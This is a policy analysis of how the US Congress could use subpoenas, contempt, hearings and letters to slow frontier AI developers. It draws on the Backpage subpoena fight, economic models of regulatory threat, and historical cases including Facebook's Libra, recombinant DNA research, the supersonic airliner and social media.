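A civil suit is more likely to produce the information. Congress asks a federal judge to order compliance, and anyone who then refuses is in contempt of court. A 1978 statute, 28 U.S.C. 1365, gives the federal district court in Washington power to hear such suits from the Senate. Its current wording, as reprinted on the website CustomsMobile, covers subpoenas to "any natural person" and to bodies acting under state authority. It does not name private companies, so it is safer for the Senate to subpoena an executive. In the 2023–24 Congress, the Senate authorised such a suit against the chief executive of Steward Health Care, a hospital company.

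The full Senate must pass a resolution to take an AI executive to court. Opponents can filibuster it, so Democrats would probably need some Republican votes.

The House has no equivalent statute. Co-Equal's *Civil Enforcement of Congressional Subpoenas* explains that the House maintains it can already sue under the Constitution and the Declaratory Judgment Act, a general law that lets courts declare parties' legal rights. The main test was a House committee's suit for testimony from Donald McGahn, a former White House counsel. The full appeals court in Washington ruled in 2020 that the House had standing to sue. A panel of three judges then held that no law gave it a right of action, but the court vacated that ruling after the parties settled. House committees can probably sue to enforce a subpoena, but a determined company could spend months disputing their right to do so.

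The last option, inherent contempt, bypasses both prosecutors and judges. Either chamber can order its Sergeant at Arms to arrest a witness and hold them until they cooperate or that Congress ends. Neither chamber appears to have used this power since the 1930s, but during the Watergate investigation Senator Sam Ervin got testimony from White House aides by threatening to use it. The same threat would probably be less effective against OpenAI, whose lawyers would know that today's Senate is unlikely to jail the company's head.

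### The Backpage case

Most companies give in long before an arrest or a lawsuit. Inside Political Law's *The Senate's District Court Win in the Backpage Subpoena Fight* (2016) argues that few can bear the bad publicity of contempt proceedings. Backpage.com, a classified advertising site, was an exception. Its "adult" section carried advertisements for sexual services, and the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations suspected that traffickers were using it to sell women and children. In April 2015 the subcommittee asked how the site screened its advertisements. Backpage sent its general counsel for an interview but did not answer the follow-up questions.

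The table gives a timeline of the dispute, starting with the first subpoena. The last column shows how many new models a developer would have released by each date if it released one every two and a half months, the time between Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

| Date | Event | Days since first subpoena | New models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 July 2015 | The subcommittee subpoenas Backpage | 0 | 0 |
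| 1 October 2015 | It withdraws that subpoena and issues one to the chief executive, Carl Ferrer | 86 | 1 |
| 17 March 2016 | The Senate authorises a lawsuit | 254 | 3 |
| 5 August 2016 | A federal judge orders Ferrer to comply | 395 | 5 |
| 13 September 2016 | The Supreme Court refuses to block the order, and Ferrer hands over about 110,000 pages | 434 | 5 |
| 10 January 2017 | The subcommittee holds its last hearing and closes the investigation | 553 | 7 |

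Tatel describes the second subpoena as an attempt to end the stalemate. Naming Ferrer personally also brought the case clearly within the Senate's statute. Ferrer produced a few documents and refused to search for more, arguing that the subpoena violated the First Amendment and exceeded the subcommittee's authority. In the first ruling in *Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations v. Ferrer*, Collyer (2016) rejected his objections, but he obeyed only after three courts had refused to suspend her order. He then claimed attorney-client privilege over some of the remaining papers, and the subcommittee never received those.

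The Senate had almost everything in its favour, including a specific statute, a unanimous vote and an unpopular opponent, and still waited more than fourteen months for most of the documents. An AI developer that resisted as hard as that opponent could release five newer models in that time. This estimate is based on one short interval between releases at one company, and a developer that wanted to keep its customers and investors would probably settle sooner. Even so, a company can comply slowly without openly refusing, and it can continue training models during the dispute.

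The appeals court dismissed the case as moot in May 2017 and vacated the rulings against Ferrer. The dismissal ended what had looked like a rare chance for judges to decide whether Congress can compel privileged documents, according to Inside Political Law's *D.C. Circuit Dismisses Major Case Concerning Attorney-Client Privilege, Congressional Investigations* (2017). Another company that resists a demand for such documents can still raise the question.

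Backpage closed its adult section in the United States on 9 January 2017, the day before the final hearing, and blamed government censorship. The subcommittee had no power to order the closure, but it had gathered evidence that the company edited advertisements to remove signs of crime, and it was about to publish its report. Visa and Mastercard had stopped handling Backpage's payments in 2015 after a campaign by an Illinois sheriff, and California prosecutors had charged Ferrer in 2016. The investigation probably influenced the timing, but given these other pressures, it is hard to say whether the section would have survived without it. Many of the advertisers moved to the site's dating pages. Backpage stayed online until April 2018, when the FBI seized it as part of a criminal case.

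## How could hearings and letters change a company's plans without a law?

A company gives in to Congress when it expects that continuing with its plans would hurt it more than changing them. The harm may come from a future law, lawsuits and regulators, a damaged reputation, executives' lost time, or nervous investors. Of these, economists have studied the threat of a law most closely.

### The threat of a law

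A hearing can put a subject on television and show members that a bill would be popular. A company that fears the bill may then give something up voluntarily, hoping that Congress will lose interest. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) modelled this bargain in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. In their model, the public has to spend time and money to get a law passed. If companies improve their conduct enough that a law is no longer worth that effort, nobody campaigns for one. Maxwell and colleagues also found that companies released fewer toxic chemicals when the threat of regulation grew, which they measured by the membership of conservation groups. This logic implies that companies will do no more than they need to, so the public may get less than a law would have given it.

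American drug companies faced such a threat in 1993, when President Clinton's health care task force was considering price controls. Ellison and Wolfram (2006), in *Coordinating on Lower Prices*, studied 106 of the best-selling prescription drugs. They estimated each company's exposure to controls from the share of its drugs that went to the elderly and the years left on its patents. The more exposed companies were more likely to increase their political contributions and to settle on a common percentage price increase.

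Growth in the industry's research spending also slowed during the debate, more than sales growth did. Ellison and Wolfram suggest that companies saw less reason to develop drugs whose prices the government might control, but concede that other changes in the industry could explain the slowdown. Clinton's final plan contained no price controls on drugs, and Congress never passed it. The threat of a law may therefore have slowed research, which is the effect that advocates of slowing AI would want from a hearing. But the drug companies faced a president whose own party controlled Congress, while in 2027 the president will be the main obstacle to a law.

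Drug companies could show restraint most visibly by holding down their published list prices, because the discounted prices that buyers actually paid were usually confidential. An AI developer has a similar reason to postpone a release but continue its training runs as planned, since outsiders can see a delayed release more easily than a change in training.

### When is a delay worth its cost?

A company that cares only about money should delay when

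Δ*p* × *L* > *C*

where Δ*p* is the fall in the probability of a law that the delay would bring about, *L* is what the law would cost the company, and *C* is the cost of the delay.

In an invented example, a law would cost a developer $20 billion, and postponing a release by six weeks would cost it $600 million. If the delay cuts the chance of the law from 30 to 25 per cent, the expected saving is 0.05 × $20 billion, or $1 billion, so the developer should wait. The developer would break even if the chance fell by three percentage points.

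Even a likely law gives the company no reason to wait if Congress will pass it whatever the company does, because Δ*p* is then zero. A hearing works best when the chair makes the threat depend on the company's conduct, for example by promising to add a testing requirement to the annual defence bill unless the company waits for outside tests.

The threat of a law also gives a developer little reason to delay if the law is very unlikely to pass. If the chance is only 2 per cent, a delay that removed it entirely would save the developer just $400 million. This is a real difficulty because President Trump could veto a law, and Claims Journal reports that any AI law is unlikely to pass while he is in office. But Ed Mills, who manages policy research at the financial firm Raymond James, told Reuters that the probability is much higher than people expect, because a crisis could build enough support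 to overcome the president's opposition.

The law would also burden some companies more than others. Anthropic says it wants binding rules, and a developer that expects a law to hurt its rivals more than itself has little reason to prevent one.

For hearings and letters to slow a company down, delay must also be its cheapest way to make a law less likely. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz found in experiments that fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes reduced support for strict regulation among voters, activists and government officials. If a promise to hire an auditor would satisfy Congress, no developer would delay a release and lose six weeks of sales.

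### Several companies under one threat

Now suppose that five identical developers face the same law. If all of them delay, the probability falls by five points, and each contributes one point. A developer that waits alone saves itself 0.01 × $20 billion, or $200 million, and loses $600 million. So none of them waits, even though each would be $400 million better off if they all did. With *n* identical companies, the condition becomes

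(Δ*p* / *n*) × *L* > *C*

where Δ*p* is now the fall in probability if everyone delays. With these numbers, two companies are enough to break it. Rivals that carry on may also take customers from the company that waits, which raises *C*.

Credit card companies received this free benefit when Congress threatened to cap their interest rates. Ellison and Wolfram cite a 2000 study by the economist Victor Stango, who found that when one issuer announced a rate cut, its competitors' share prices rose too. Bigger issuers were more likely to cut, perhaps because they had more to lose. A dominant AI developer might likewise find it worth acting alone, especially if its own model had caused the alarm.

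The problem eases if Congress will be satisfied only when every company joins. A single refusal would then cost each developer the full five points, worth $1 billion, so each should wait if it trusts the other four. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz found the strongest effects when all the companies in an industry took part. But companies need a way to build that trust, and antitrust law limits what they can agree to. The drug industry's trade association asked the Justice Department for an exemption so it could keep its members from raising prices faster than inflation. The department refused, but the companies seem to have coordinated anyway.

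A company that restrains itself first also takes a risk. Lyon and Maxwell point out in *Self-Regulation and Regulatory Discretion* (2016) that if voluntary restraint fails to prevent a law, regulators may demand more from the companies that showed the most restraint. For example, a developer that waits two months for outside tests has shown regulators that it can tolerate the delay.

### Lawsuits and regulators

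Oversight can also increase a company's legal risk under existing laws. Suppose a committee publishes an internal memo in which engineers warned that a model was unsafe. People harmed by the model can cite the memo in court, shareholders can compare it with what the company told them, and the Federal Trade Commission can compare it with the company's advertising. The company might then delay its next release to do more tests.

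A company might also respond to hearings and letters by writing fewer memos. National Law Review advises AI companies to make sure their public statements about safety match their internal records, and to review their rules on keeping documents and protecting legal privilege. Companies could follow that advice by becoming more honest or more guarded.

Pressure on regulators can also work, and the evidence for this is better than the evidence for companies. In *Congress in the Administrative State*, Feinstein (2018) collected 14,431 criticisms of federal agencies made by inspectors general, the Government Accountability Office and newspaper editorials from the early 1990s to the early 2010s. Feinstein compared problems that led to a hearing within a year with similar problems that did not, matching them on eleven characteristics such as press attention and the political leanings of the agency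 and committee. Problems that got a hearing were 18.5 per cent less likely to recur in the following year. By this estimate, hearings prevent about 47 recurrences a year, out of an average of 656 problems.

A hearing can have uneven effects. In 2002, members of Congress criticised the road safety regulator for failing to build a database of vehicle and tyre defects, and it finished the first phase within nine months. At the same hearing, they complained about a late rule on tyre-pressure warnings, which was still unfinished more than two and a half years later.

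Matching cannot rule out that committees chose problems the agencies were already about to fix. Feinstein assumes, but does not test, that hearings work largely because Congress could follow up with legislation against the agency. Unlike AI developers, agencies also depend on Congress for their budgets and legal powers, so a hearing would probably change a developer's conduct less often.

### Who raises the alarm?

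All this assumes that a committee knows which documents to ask for. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) argued that Congress sensibly prefers responding to outsiders' complaints ("fire alarms") to searching for problems itself ("police patrols"). Responding to complaints lets members take credit for helping aggrieved voters without spending time on conduct that bothers nobody.

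Congress can rely on complaints to oversee agencies because people usually know when an agency has treated them badly. A model in training has no users to complain, and only the company's staff and any outside evaluators it has let in can see what the model does. The Federalist Society's *Oversight or Abdication* lists whistleblowers, interest groups and constituents as the people who bring complaints to Congress. For unreleased models, Congress would have to rely mainly on whistleblowers, along with any incidents the company reports itself. The alternative would be to place technical inspectors inside the companies, but committees have neither the staff nor the legal right to do that.

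Federal law protects these whistleblowers only in part. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 covers employees of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud, including to a member or committee of Congress. A frightening test result would involve securities fraud only if the company misled investors about it. California's frontier AI law protects staff who handle the most serious risks if they report a grave danger to the state's attorney general or a federal authority, but it is less clear whether a congressional committee counts as a federal authority. In May 2025 Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect employees who tell Congress about serious AI dangers even when the company has broken no law. The bill will lapse on 3 January unless Congress passes it by then.

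In October, House Democrats sent developers a letter asking for incident reports, trying to create a "fire alarm" that would alert Congress to problems. Senator Cantwell wants to make incident reporting mandatory. While it remains voluntary, the company that discloses the most gives Congress the most to investigate. Anthropic let METR study its pace of research and now faces calls for a subpoena. Other developers may well decide to refuse such studies, since they would then have no such report to hand over.

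A whistleblower still needs a committee that wants to listen. Ban, Park and You compiled data on 74,082 hearings and 755,540 witnesses from 1960 to 2018 for *How Are Politicians Informed?* In their book *Hearings on the Hill* (2024), they argue that partisanship and the contest for control of government shape what information legislators collect. Their argument suggests that an engineer whose story embarrasses both parties may struggle to find a committee willing to hear it. They study what Congress learns and from whom, but not whether companies behave differently after hearings.

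### Reputation and executives' time

A formal investigation can make an accusation more damaging. In *Investigating the President*, Kriner and Schickler (2014) examined 3,507 hearings on alleged misconduct in the executive branch between 1953 and 2006. They estimated that 20 more days of such hearings in a month cut the president's approval rating by about 2.5 percentage points. Because unpopular presidents attract more investigations, Kriner and Schickler used the number of days Congress was in session to separate cause from effect. Routine oversight hearings had no detectable effect.

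They also showed mock news stories about President Obama's environmental rules to 1,167 adults online. An accusation of abuse of power lowered Obama's approval by 8 points when it came from a Democratic-led committee and by 5.5 points when it came from a Republican-led one, though the second result was only borderline significant. The same accusation from "some political observers" made no clear difference. People seem to take a charge more seriously when it comes from Congress, but they can disapprove of a company and still use its chatbot.

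Hearings may also damage organisations that were not investigated. Venturini (2023), in *The Imperfect Union*, studied the Senate's televised hearings on union corruption from 1957 to 1960. Public approval of unions fell from 75 to 65 per cent between January and September 1957. In the early 1960s, unions were less likely to win workplace elections in counties where they had been strong before the hearings, even where the committee had investigated no local branch. Unions did not do significantly worse in counties with more investigated branches. A 1959 law that followed the hearings also imposed new costs on unions, so reputation may not explain the whole effect. If AI companies share a reputation, a careful developer could suffer for another's conduct, and each developer would gain less from restraint.

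When companies respond to hearings, they often try to improve their image. *Political Costs and Strategic Corporate Communication* (Cuny, Kim and Mehta, 2022) analysed 450 testimonies by 213 companies between 2015 and 2019. After an industry's companies had testified at least three times in a year, its advertising rose 132 per cent more in the constituencies of politicians on the relevant committees than elsewhere. In a University of Chicago dissertation, Huang found that companies issued more press releases about social responsibility, mostly about less costly activities, when a senator from their state chaired a relevant committee. Delaying a model is expensive, and both results suggest that companies try cheap remedies, though neither rules out deeper changes.

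Staff could matter more than customers. If testimony revealed that managers had overruled a safety warning, researchers might leave for a rival or refuse to work on the next model. That would slow development directly, but none of these studies looked at resignations.

An inquiry also takes up the time of executives and staff. Lawyers search for documents, engineers explain them, and the chief executive rehearses for the hearing. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30 researchers each lose four weeks in a year. A developer with 1,000 researchers would lose 120 working weeks, or about 0.2 per cent of its research time that year. The loss would matter more if it fell on the few people who approve training runs, but a large company can leave most of the response to its lawyers.

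### Investors and the November sell-off

A hearing could slow a developer more by worrying its investors than by taking up its executives' time. If the hearing makes investors expect a law, they may demand better terms or refuse to put in more money. The developer would then order fewer chips for later training runs. *Evaluating Congressional Investigation Risk in Deal Diligence* (2026), a guide by the law firm Covington, says that congressional investigators increasingly examine routine business decisions, including product launches, and that sophisticated investors now take this risk into account.

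Researchers have used event studies to test how investors react to hearings. These studies compare a company's share price around a hearing with the price expected without it. The results conflict. A University of Texas thesis, *A source of new information?*, examined 99 companies that testified at 117 hearings on business regulation between 2000 and 2005. Testimony lowered their share prices, with the largest falls for politically sensitive companies and at Senate hearings. Even with every unfavourable condition combined, prices fell by 1.6 per cent, about half the standard deviation of a day's returns.

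*Market reactions to non-market strategy* (Ridge, Ingram and colleagues, 2019) found the opposite in 622 testimonies by Fortune 500 representatives between 2004 and 2014. Share prices rose, and rose more when a senior executive faced hostile questions. Ridge and colleagues think investors take an invitation to testify as a sign of political influence. Walton College's *How Investors React to Congressional Testimony* (2019) adds that investors who look into a hostile hearing are often reassured. The samples differ, and committees announce most hearings in advance, so some of the reaction may come before the hearing. On this evidence, an ordinary hearing is unlikely to frighten investors enough to delay a training run.

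Technology shares fell much further on 5 November 2026, when the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, lost 5.5 per cent, according to The Next Web. Reuters blamed fears about Congress and about returns on AI spending, but the size of the fall doesn't show how much each contributed. Either could account for most of it.

The two fears also overlap, because a law that delayed new models would reduce the return on data centres. The timing of the crash does not show which fear caused it. Americans voted on Tuesday and the crash came on Thursday, so investors had already had a full day to react to the election. Also on Thursday, Chuck Schumer, the expected Senate majority leader, said that protecting consumers from the energy costs of data centres would be a priority, and METR published its assessment of Anthropic.

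Still, the sell-off is reasonable evidence that some investors thought the new Congress could cost AI companies money. It is weak evidence about the effect of hearings, because the Democrats also planned bills on electricity costs, model testing and liability. An economist could isolate the political effect by comparing companies that Congress threatened to different degrees, as Ellison and Wolfram did with drug makers. That would be difficult here because the companies most exposed to a law on frontier AI are also among those spending the most on data centres.

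## Has congressional pressure slowed other technologies?

Congress has put pressure on at least four technologies. Facebook gave up its digital currency, Boeing gave up its supersonic airliner, biologists put off some gene-splicing experiments for months or years, and social media companies carried on much as before. The results differed mainly because different people had the power to block each technology, and they were seldom the members of Congress holding the hearing.

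### Facebook's Libra, 2019–2022

On 18 June 2019, Facebook announced Libra, a currency that people would send through Messenger and WhatsApp. Libra would be a stablecoin, a currency designed to hold a steady value, and would be backed by a reserve of bank deposits and short-term government debt. An association in Geneva, made up of Facebook and 27 other members, would run it from early 2020, according to the House Financial Services Committee's staff memo *An Examination of Facebook and Its Impact on the Financial Services* (2019).

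In early July, Maxine Waters, who chaired that committee, and several colleagues asked Facebook and its partners to stop work on Libra immediately. In their letter, quoted in *US lawmakers formally demand a halt to Facebook's Libra cryptocurrency* (2019), they promised to hold hearings during the moratorium and warned that Libra might otherwise become "too big to fail". They had no power to impose a moratorium, and Facebook kept working on the project.

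About a week later Jerome Powell, chair of the Federal Reserve, told the same committee that Libra "cannot go forward" until Facebook dealt with concerns about privacy, money laundering, consumer protection and financial stability. The Federal Reserve supervises many American banks, so Powell's objection mattered more than the letter.

David Marcus, who led the project, testified in the Senate on 16 July and in the House the next day. The House hearing was much harsher, according to the Office of Rep. Sylvia Garcia's *Facebook currency chief faces withering questioning from Democrats in Congress* (2019). SIFMA's *House Financial Services Committee Hearing on Facebook's Digital Currency* (2019) records that Marcus promised there not to launch Libra until he had addressed regulators' concerns. This made the launch date depend on regulators rather than Congress, and he did not agree to stop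 development.

Foreign governments objected too. France and Germany agreed to block Libra. Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, told the British parliament that Libra would either be regulated properly or not happen (Fortune, 2019).

Libra's partners began to leave in October, starting with PayPal on the 4th. The following week two Democratic senators, Brian Schatz and Sherrod Brown, wrote to the chief executives of Visa, Mastercard and Stripe. In the letter to Visa, reprinted in the Office of Senator Brian Schatz's *Schatz, Brown Warn Payments Providers Of Risks With Libra Association*, they warned that a company that joined could expect close scrutiny of "all payment activities", including those unconnected with Libra. Republicans controlled the Senate, so neither senator could have issued a subpoena.

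By 14 October all three companies had left, as had eBay, Mercado Pago and Booking, and the association formally began with 21 members. The letter probably hurried some of them out, but it can't explain every departure, because PayPal left before it was sent and the senators didn't write to eBay, Mercado Pago or Booking. The senators did have leverage over Visa, which stood to gain little from Libra in the short run and had a very large regulated business to protect.

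Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, testified on 23 October. Committee members had drafted bills to keep large technology platforms out of finance and to regulate stablecoins as securities, but Congress passed neither. The project continued for two more years with a reduced scope and a new name, Diem.

In May 2021 the Diem Association chose Silvergate, a Californian bank, to issue a dollar version of the currency, which gave the Federal Reserve a direct say. *Mark Zuckerberg's stablecoin ambitions unravel with Diem sale talks* (Baker, Hamilton and Kharif, 2022) cites unnamed people who said Federal Reserve officials told Silvergate that summer that they were uneasy about the plan and could not assure the bank they would allow it. Five Democratic senators wrote to Zuckerberg in October 2021 calling for a shutdown, according to The Block's *Diem Association confirms sale of crypto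 payment network to Silvergate*, but by then the Federal Reserve had withheld its assurance.

On 31 January 2022 the Diem Association announced that it had sold its assets to Silvergate, for $182 million according to DW's *Facebook's crypto project sold amid regulatory pressure*. In the association's *Statement by Diem CEO Stuart Levey on the Sale* (2022), Levey said talks with federal regulators had made it clear that the project "could not move ahead".

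Congress may still have influenced the regulators. Ledger Insights quotes a later account by Marcus, who had heard that Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen told Powell that letting the project proceed would be "political suicide". Marcus admits that he was not present, and he has an obvious interest in blaming politics. He also says the Federal Reserve's top lawyer told the banks that it could not stop them from launching. If that is right, the Federal Reserve never used a formal veto, but banks that depend on their supervisor's goodwill usually heed its informal objections.

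Congressional pressure ended one company's product, but other companies kept issuing stablecoins. In 2025 Congress passed a law that lets them do so under federal rules.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974–1978

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. They usually grew the result, called recombinant DNA, in *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) traces the safety debate to 1971, when a Stanford graduate student, Janet Mertz, described her plan to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*. Her course instructor, Robert Pollack, was alarmed and contacted her supervisor, Paul Berg, and Mertz dropped the plan.

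In July 1974 Berg and other leading researchers published a letter asking colleagues to postpone experiments that would give bacteria a resistance gene new to their species, or that would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids, which are small rings of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria. Most other gene splicing could continue. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the pause with safety precautions that were stricter for experiments judged riskier.

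Scientists had therefore started the moratorium, narrowed it and largely ended it themselves. Their main funder, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), turned the Asilomar principles into detailed guidelines in June 1976. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) explains that the guidelines bound only research that NIH supported, but that other federal agencies soon applied them to the work they funded. Scientists followed them partly out of professional duty and partly because they feared losing their grants, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*.

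Congress became seriously involved only after that. Members introduced twelve bills in the 1977–78 Congress. One proposal would have stopped all the research until someone had assessed the risks, and others would have licensed laboratories. Four committees held long hearings in 1977. Two bills got through committee, but neither chamber voted on either.

Scientists lobbied hard against the bills to regulate recombinant DNA research. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, an opinion piece from the time, mentions a letter to Congress in which 137 people at a research conference opposed the main Senate bill. The Harvard Crimson reported that the bill's sponsor, Edward Kennedy, wanted to let cities set stricter rules than Washington's, while the House version would have overridden local rules. Meanwhile, researchers were finding that the dangers were smaller than they had first feared, which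 removed much of the reason for a law.

The guidelines did slow research. Donald Fredrickson, who ran NIH at the time, recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that they needed revising within six months but stayed "practically frozen" for two and a half years. He calls the period an unprecedented curtailment of biology experiments. He attributes the delay to the lack of any procedure for changing the rules, to government lawyers, and to activists who demanded more consultation. Congressional attention may have made officials more cautious, but Fredrickson does not blame it for the delay.

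Congress could not pause the research, but the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, did so locally for some months. At the council's request, Harvard and MIT suspended experiments at the second-highest containment level while a citizens' board studied them. Time's *Doomsday* reports that the council let the work resume in February 1977, under rules only slightly stricter than those from NIH.

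Private companies are the closest parallel to AI developers, and accounts differ on why they followed the rules. Johnson says companies mostly complied voluntarily, but the National Library of Medicine says the Food and Drug Administration and other agencies compelled the few private laboratories in the field to comply.

Genentech, a start-up racing to make human insulin in bacteria, avoided the strictest rules, which dealt with natural DNA from animals and people because it might carry unknown virus fragments. Its partners built the insulin gene from chemicals instead. According to Yi, one of those partners later told an interviewer that the controversy had influenced this change of plan. Genentech succeeded in September 1978, before the looser guidelines took effect. A rival team led by Walter Gilbert of Harvard had to take its experiments to a maximum-containment laboratory in Britain.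 Another group, at the University of California, San Francisco, used a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified and eventually destroyed the clones it had made.

So the rules held back academic laboratories more than the company that won the race. NIH also relaxed the rules quickly once fears faded, and by July 1981 it had exempted experiments with the strain of *E. coli* used in about 80 per cent of studies.

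### The supersonic airliner, ended in 1971

In 1963, President Kennedy committed the federal government to developing a supersonic airliner. Boeing won the contract for the aircraft, and General Electric won the contract for its engines. By 1971 the programme had cost nearly $1 billion, according to *The Supersonic Transport* (2019), a 1970s case history that Princeton University has put online.

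The aircraft was in trouble long before Congress turned against it. Boeing had to abandon its original wing design, and the planned weight rose from 350,000 to 750,000 pounds. A heavier aircraft makes a louder sonic boom, the shock wave that people hear on the ground along the whole supersonic part of a flight. In 1964 the government had tested public tolerance of sonic booms by producing eight a day over Oklahoma City for five months. More than a quarter of the residents polled did not think they could learn to live with them, although these booms were weaker than those Boeing's final design would have made.

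President Nixon ordered two reviews in 1969, and both were unfavourable. One, by a panel of outside experts, recommended ending the contracts. Nixon kept that report secret and asked Congress for more money. Congress granted it by a wide margin, even though the other review had become public by then. The two senators from Washington state, where Boeing was based, chaired committees that controlled billions of dollars of spending, and few colleagues wanted to oppose them.

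Six months later the House approved the next instalment by only 176 votes to 172. The Senate rejected it in December 1970 by 52 to 41. A compromise kept the programme going until the end of March, when both chambers had to vote again. The House voted against it by 215 to 204, which NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. supersonic project set-back* called a "possible death blow". The Senate did the same by 51 to 46, after Nixon personally lobbied undecided senators, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Senate Defeats SST*. House Republicans briefly revived the programme in May, but the Senate voted it down again.

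Hearings helped turn Congress against the supersonic airliner. In May 1970 Russell Train, who chaired Nixon's own environmental council, testified that a fleet of the aircraft might damage the ozone layer. Richard Garwin, a physicist associated with the secret review, told Congress that one supersonic airliner would be as noisy on take-off as 50 jumbo jets. Most of the information in the press came from these hearings. The campaign outside Congress depended heavily on William Shurcliff, who worked evenings and weekends and built a league of about 4,000 members. Environmentalists also made the airliner an issue in the 1970 elections.

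The economic case for the aircraft was weak enough that members could change sides without much embarrassment. According to HistoryNet, airlines had ordered 122 of the aircraft, but the final Senate debate was mostly about whether it made economic sense. Time reported that Boeing laid off more than 5,000 workers and closed the factory where it had been building the prototype. Boeing did not finish the aircraft with its own money.

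Of the four cases, the supersonic transport is the clearest success for congressional pressure. Congress used arguments from oversight, but it stopped the programme by voting against its funding. The programme needed a new appropriation every year, so either chamber could kill it by refusing. Nixon (1971), in *Statement About Senate Action Disapproving Funds for the Supersonic Transport Program*, could only promise to keep up the tradition behind it, because a president cannot spend money Congress has denied.

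Supersonic passenger flight arrived anyway. The Soviet Union flew its Tu-144, and Britain and France put Concorde into service in 1976.

### Social media since 2018

Zuckerberg first testified to Congress in April 2018, after Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, gained access to private data on more than 50 million Facebook users. Executives from the large platforms have since testified about privacy, elections, extremism and children. Some of these hearings drew far more viewers than any hearing on Libra.

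Congress has passed little legislation on social media despite its hearings, and it is hard to name a major product that the hearings delayed. The TikTok law dealt with one app's ownership, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act dealt with nonconsensual intimate images. In July 2024 the Senate voted 91–3 for the Kids Online Safety Act, which would have required platforms to design their products with more care for minors, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended. Platforms did not need an agency's approval to release new features, and they paid for their own engineers.

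Instagram Kids is the best candidate for a technology that congressional pressure slowed. Facebook, Instagram's owner, was developing a version of the app for children under 13, but paused the project on 27 September 2021 (Thorbecke, 2021, *Facebook is 'pausing' development of Instagram Kids amid mounting backlash*). The Senate Commerce Committee had scheduled a hearing on children's online safety for 30 September, according to IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists.

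The hearing probably affected the timing of the pause, since the two were only three days apart. But Facebook was also under pressure from several other sources. A Wall Street Journal investigation had just revealed internal research on how Instagram affected teenagers' mental health, and Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, acknowledged that the investigation had raised many questions, according to East Idaho News' *Facebook is hitting the brakes on Instagram for kids*. NDTV names Frances Haugen, a former employee, as the source of the leaked documents. State officials were hostile too. In the Michigan Attorney General's *AG Nessel Releases Statement on Paused Instagram Kids Development* (2021), Dana Nessel welcomed the pause but complained that it did not go far enough.

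When Mosseri himself testified that December, Senator Richard Blumenthal asked him to cancel the paused project, and he would not, according to Popular Science's *Here are all the changes Instagram promised Congress it would make*. S&P Global Market Intelligence concluded that the project was "not dead".

Facebook gave up very little. The app had no users or revenue, and the company kept running regular Instagram, the subject of the leaked research. The theory of self-regulation predicts that a firm expecting a hostile hearing will look for this kind of concession.

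### What separates the cases?

The table lists the four cases, with Instagram Kids in its own row because its outcome differed from that of social media as a whole.

| Case | Dates | What Congress used | What stopped or slowed | Who had the decisive power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libra | 2019–2022 | Moratorium request, hearings, letters to partners | The launch, then the whole project | The Federal Reserve, through the issuing bank |
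| Recombinant DNA | 1974–1978 | Hearings and bills that failed | Certain experiments, for months or years | Scientists, then NIH as their funder |
| Supersonic airliner | 1963–1971 | Hearings, then refusal of funds | The American aircraft | Congress |
| Social media | Since 2018 | Hearings and a few narrow laws | Very little | The companies |
| Instagram Kids | September 2021 | A hearing three days away | One unreleased app | Facebook |

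Four conditions might explain these results: a regulator that could block the work, dependence on public money or nervous partners, a single product as the target, and few competitors. Some of the entries below are judgement calls. Libra, for instance, competed with other stablecoins, but none had Facebook's billions of users.

| Case | Regulator with a veto | Public money or nervous partners | Single product | Few competitors |
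|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libra | In practice | Partners | Yes | At its scale |
| Recombinant DNA | For funded work | Public money | No | No |
| Supersonic airliner | No, the aviation regulator ran the programme | Public money | Yes | Yes |
| Social media | No | No | No | Yes |
| Instagram Kids | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Frontier AI | Not for training | Partly | No | At home |

Dependence on outsiders fits the results best. Libra's developers needed a bank and payment companies, most gene-splicing laboratories needed federal grants, and Boeing needed an appropriation for its airliner. Social media companies needed none of these, and they kept going. A regulator's veto helps explain the results for Libra and recombinant DNA, but not for the airliner.

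The number of competitors is the least helpful factor in explaining whether pressure slowed a technology. Years of hearings barely slowed the handful of companies that dominate social media, while gene splicing slowed even though many laboratories could do it. Pressure may be easier to apply when there are few competitors, but someone must still have leverage over them.

The effect of successful pressure seems to depend on whether it targets a single product or a general technology. Congress and the regulators permanently stopped Libra and the American supersonic airliner, but others continued to work on stablecoins and supersonic flight. The restrictions on recombinant DNA covered a general technique, but they lasted only until the scientists and NIH no longer feared it.

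These cases do not show how often congressional pressure works. Suppose Congress had pressed 100 technology projects and stopped ten. A writer who picked three famous successes and one failure would calculate a success rate of 75 per cent, when the true rate was 10 per cent. Case selection could also understate the rate, because a company that quietly drops a plan after a private letter leaves historians nothing to write about. The four yes-or-no conditions can combine in 16 ways, and the table's five rows cover at most five of them. Some other factor, such as the airliner's weak economics, may matter more than any of the four.

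### Which conditions does frontier AI meet?

The need for regulatory approval ended Libra, but a frontier developer can train a model without any regulator's approval, and training is the stage where such a requirement would matter most. The government has more say over release, so a committee that wanted to repeat the Libra result would probably start there.

Developers depend on outsiders for chips, data centres and money. But the letter to Visa worked, to the extent it did, because Libra was a small gamble for a company with much to lose in its other business. Nvidia earns most of its revenue from AI and could not drop its main customers so easily. Investors are more like Libra's partners because they can invest elsewhere. However, Google and Meta can pay for much of their AI work from advertising profits, so nervous investors would not slow all five American developers equally.

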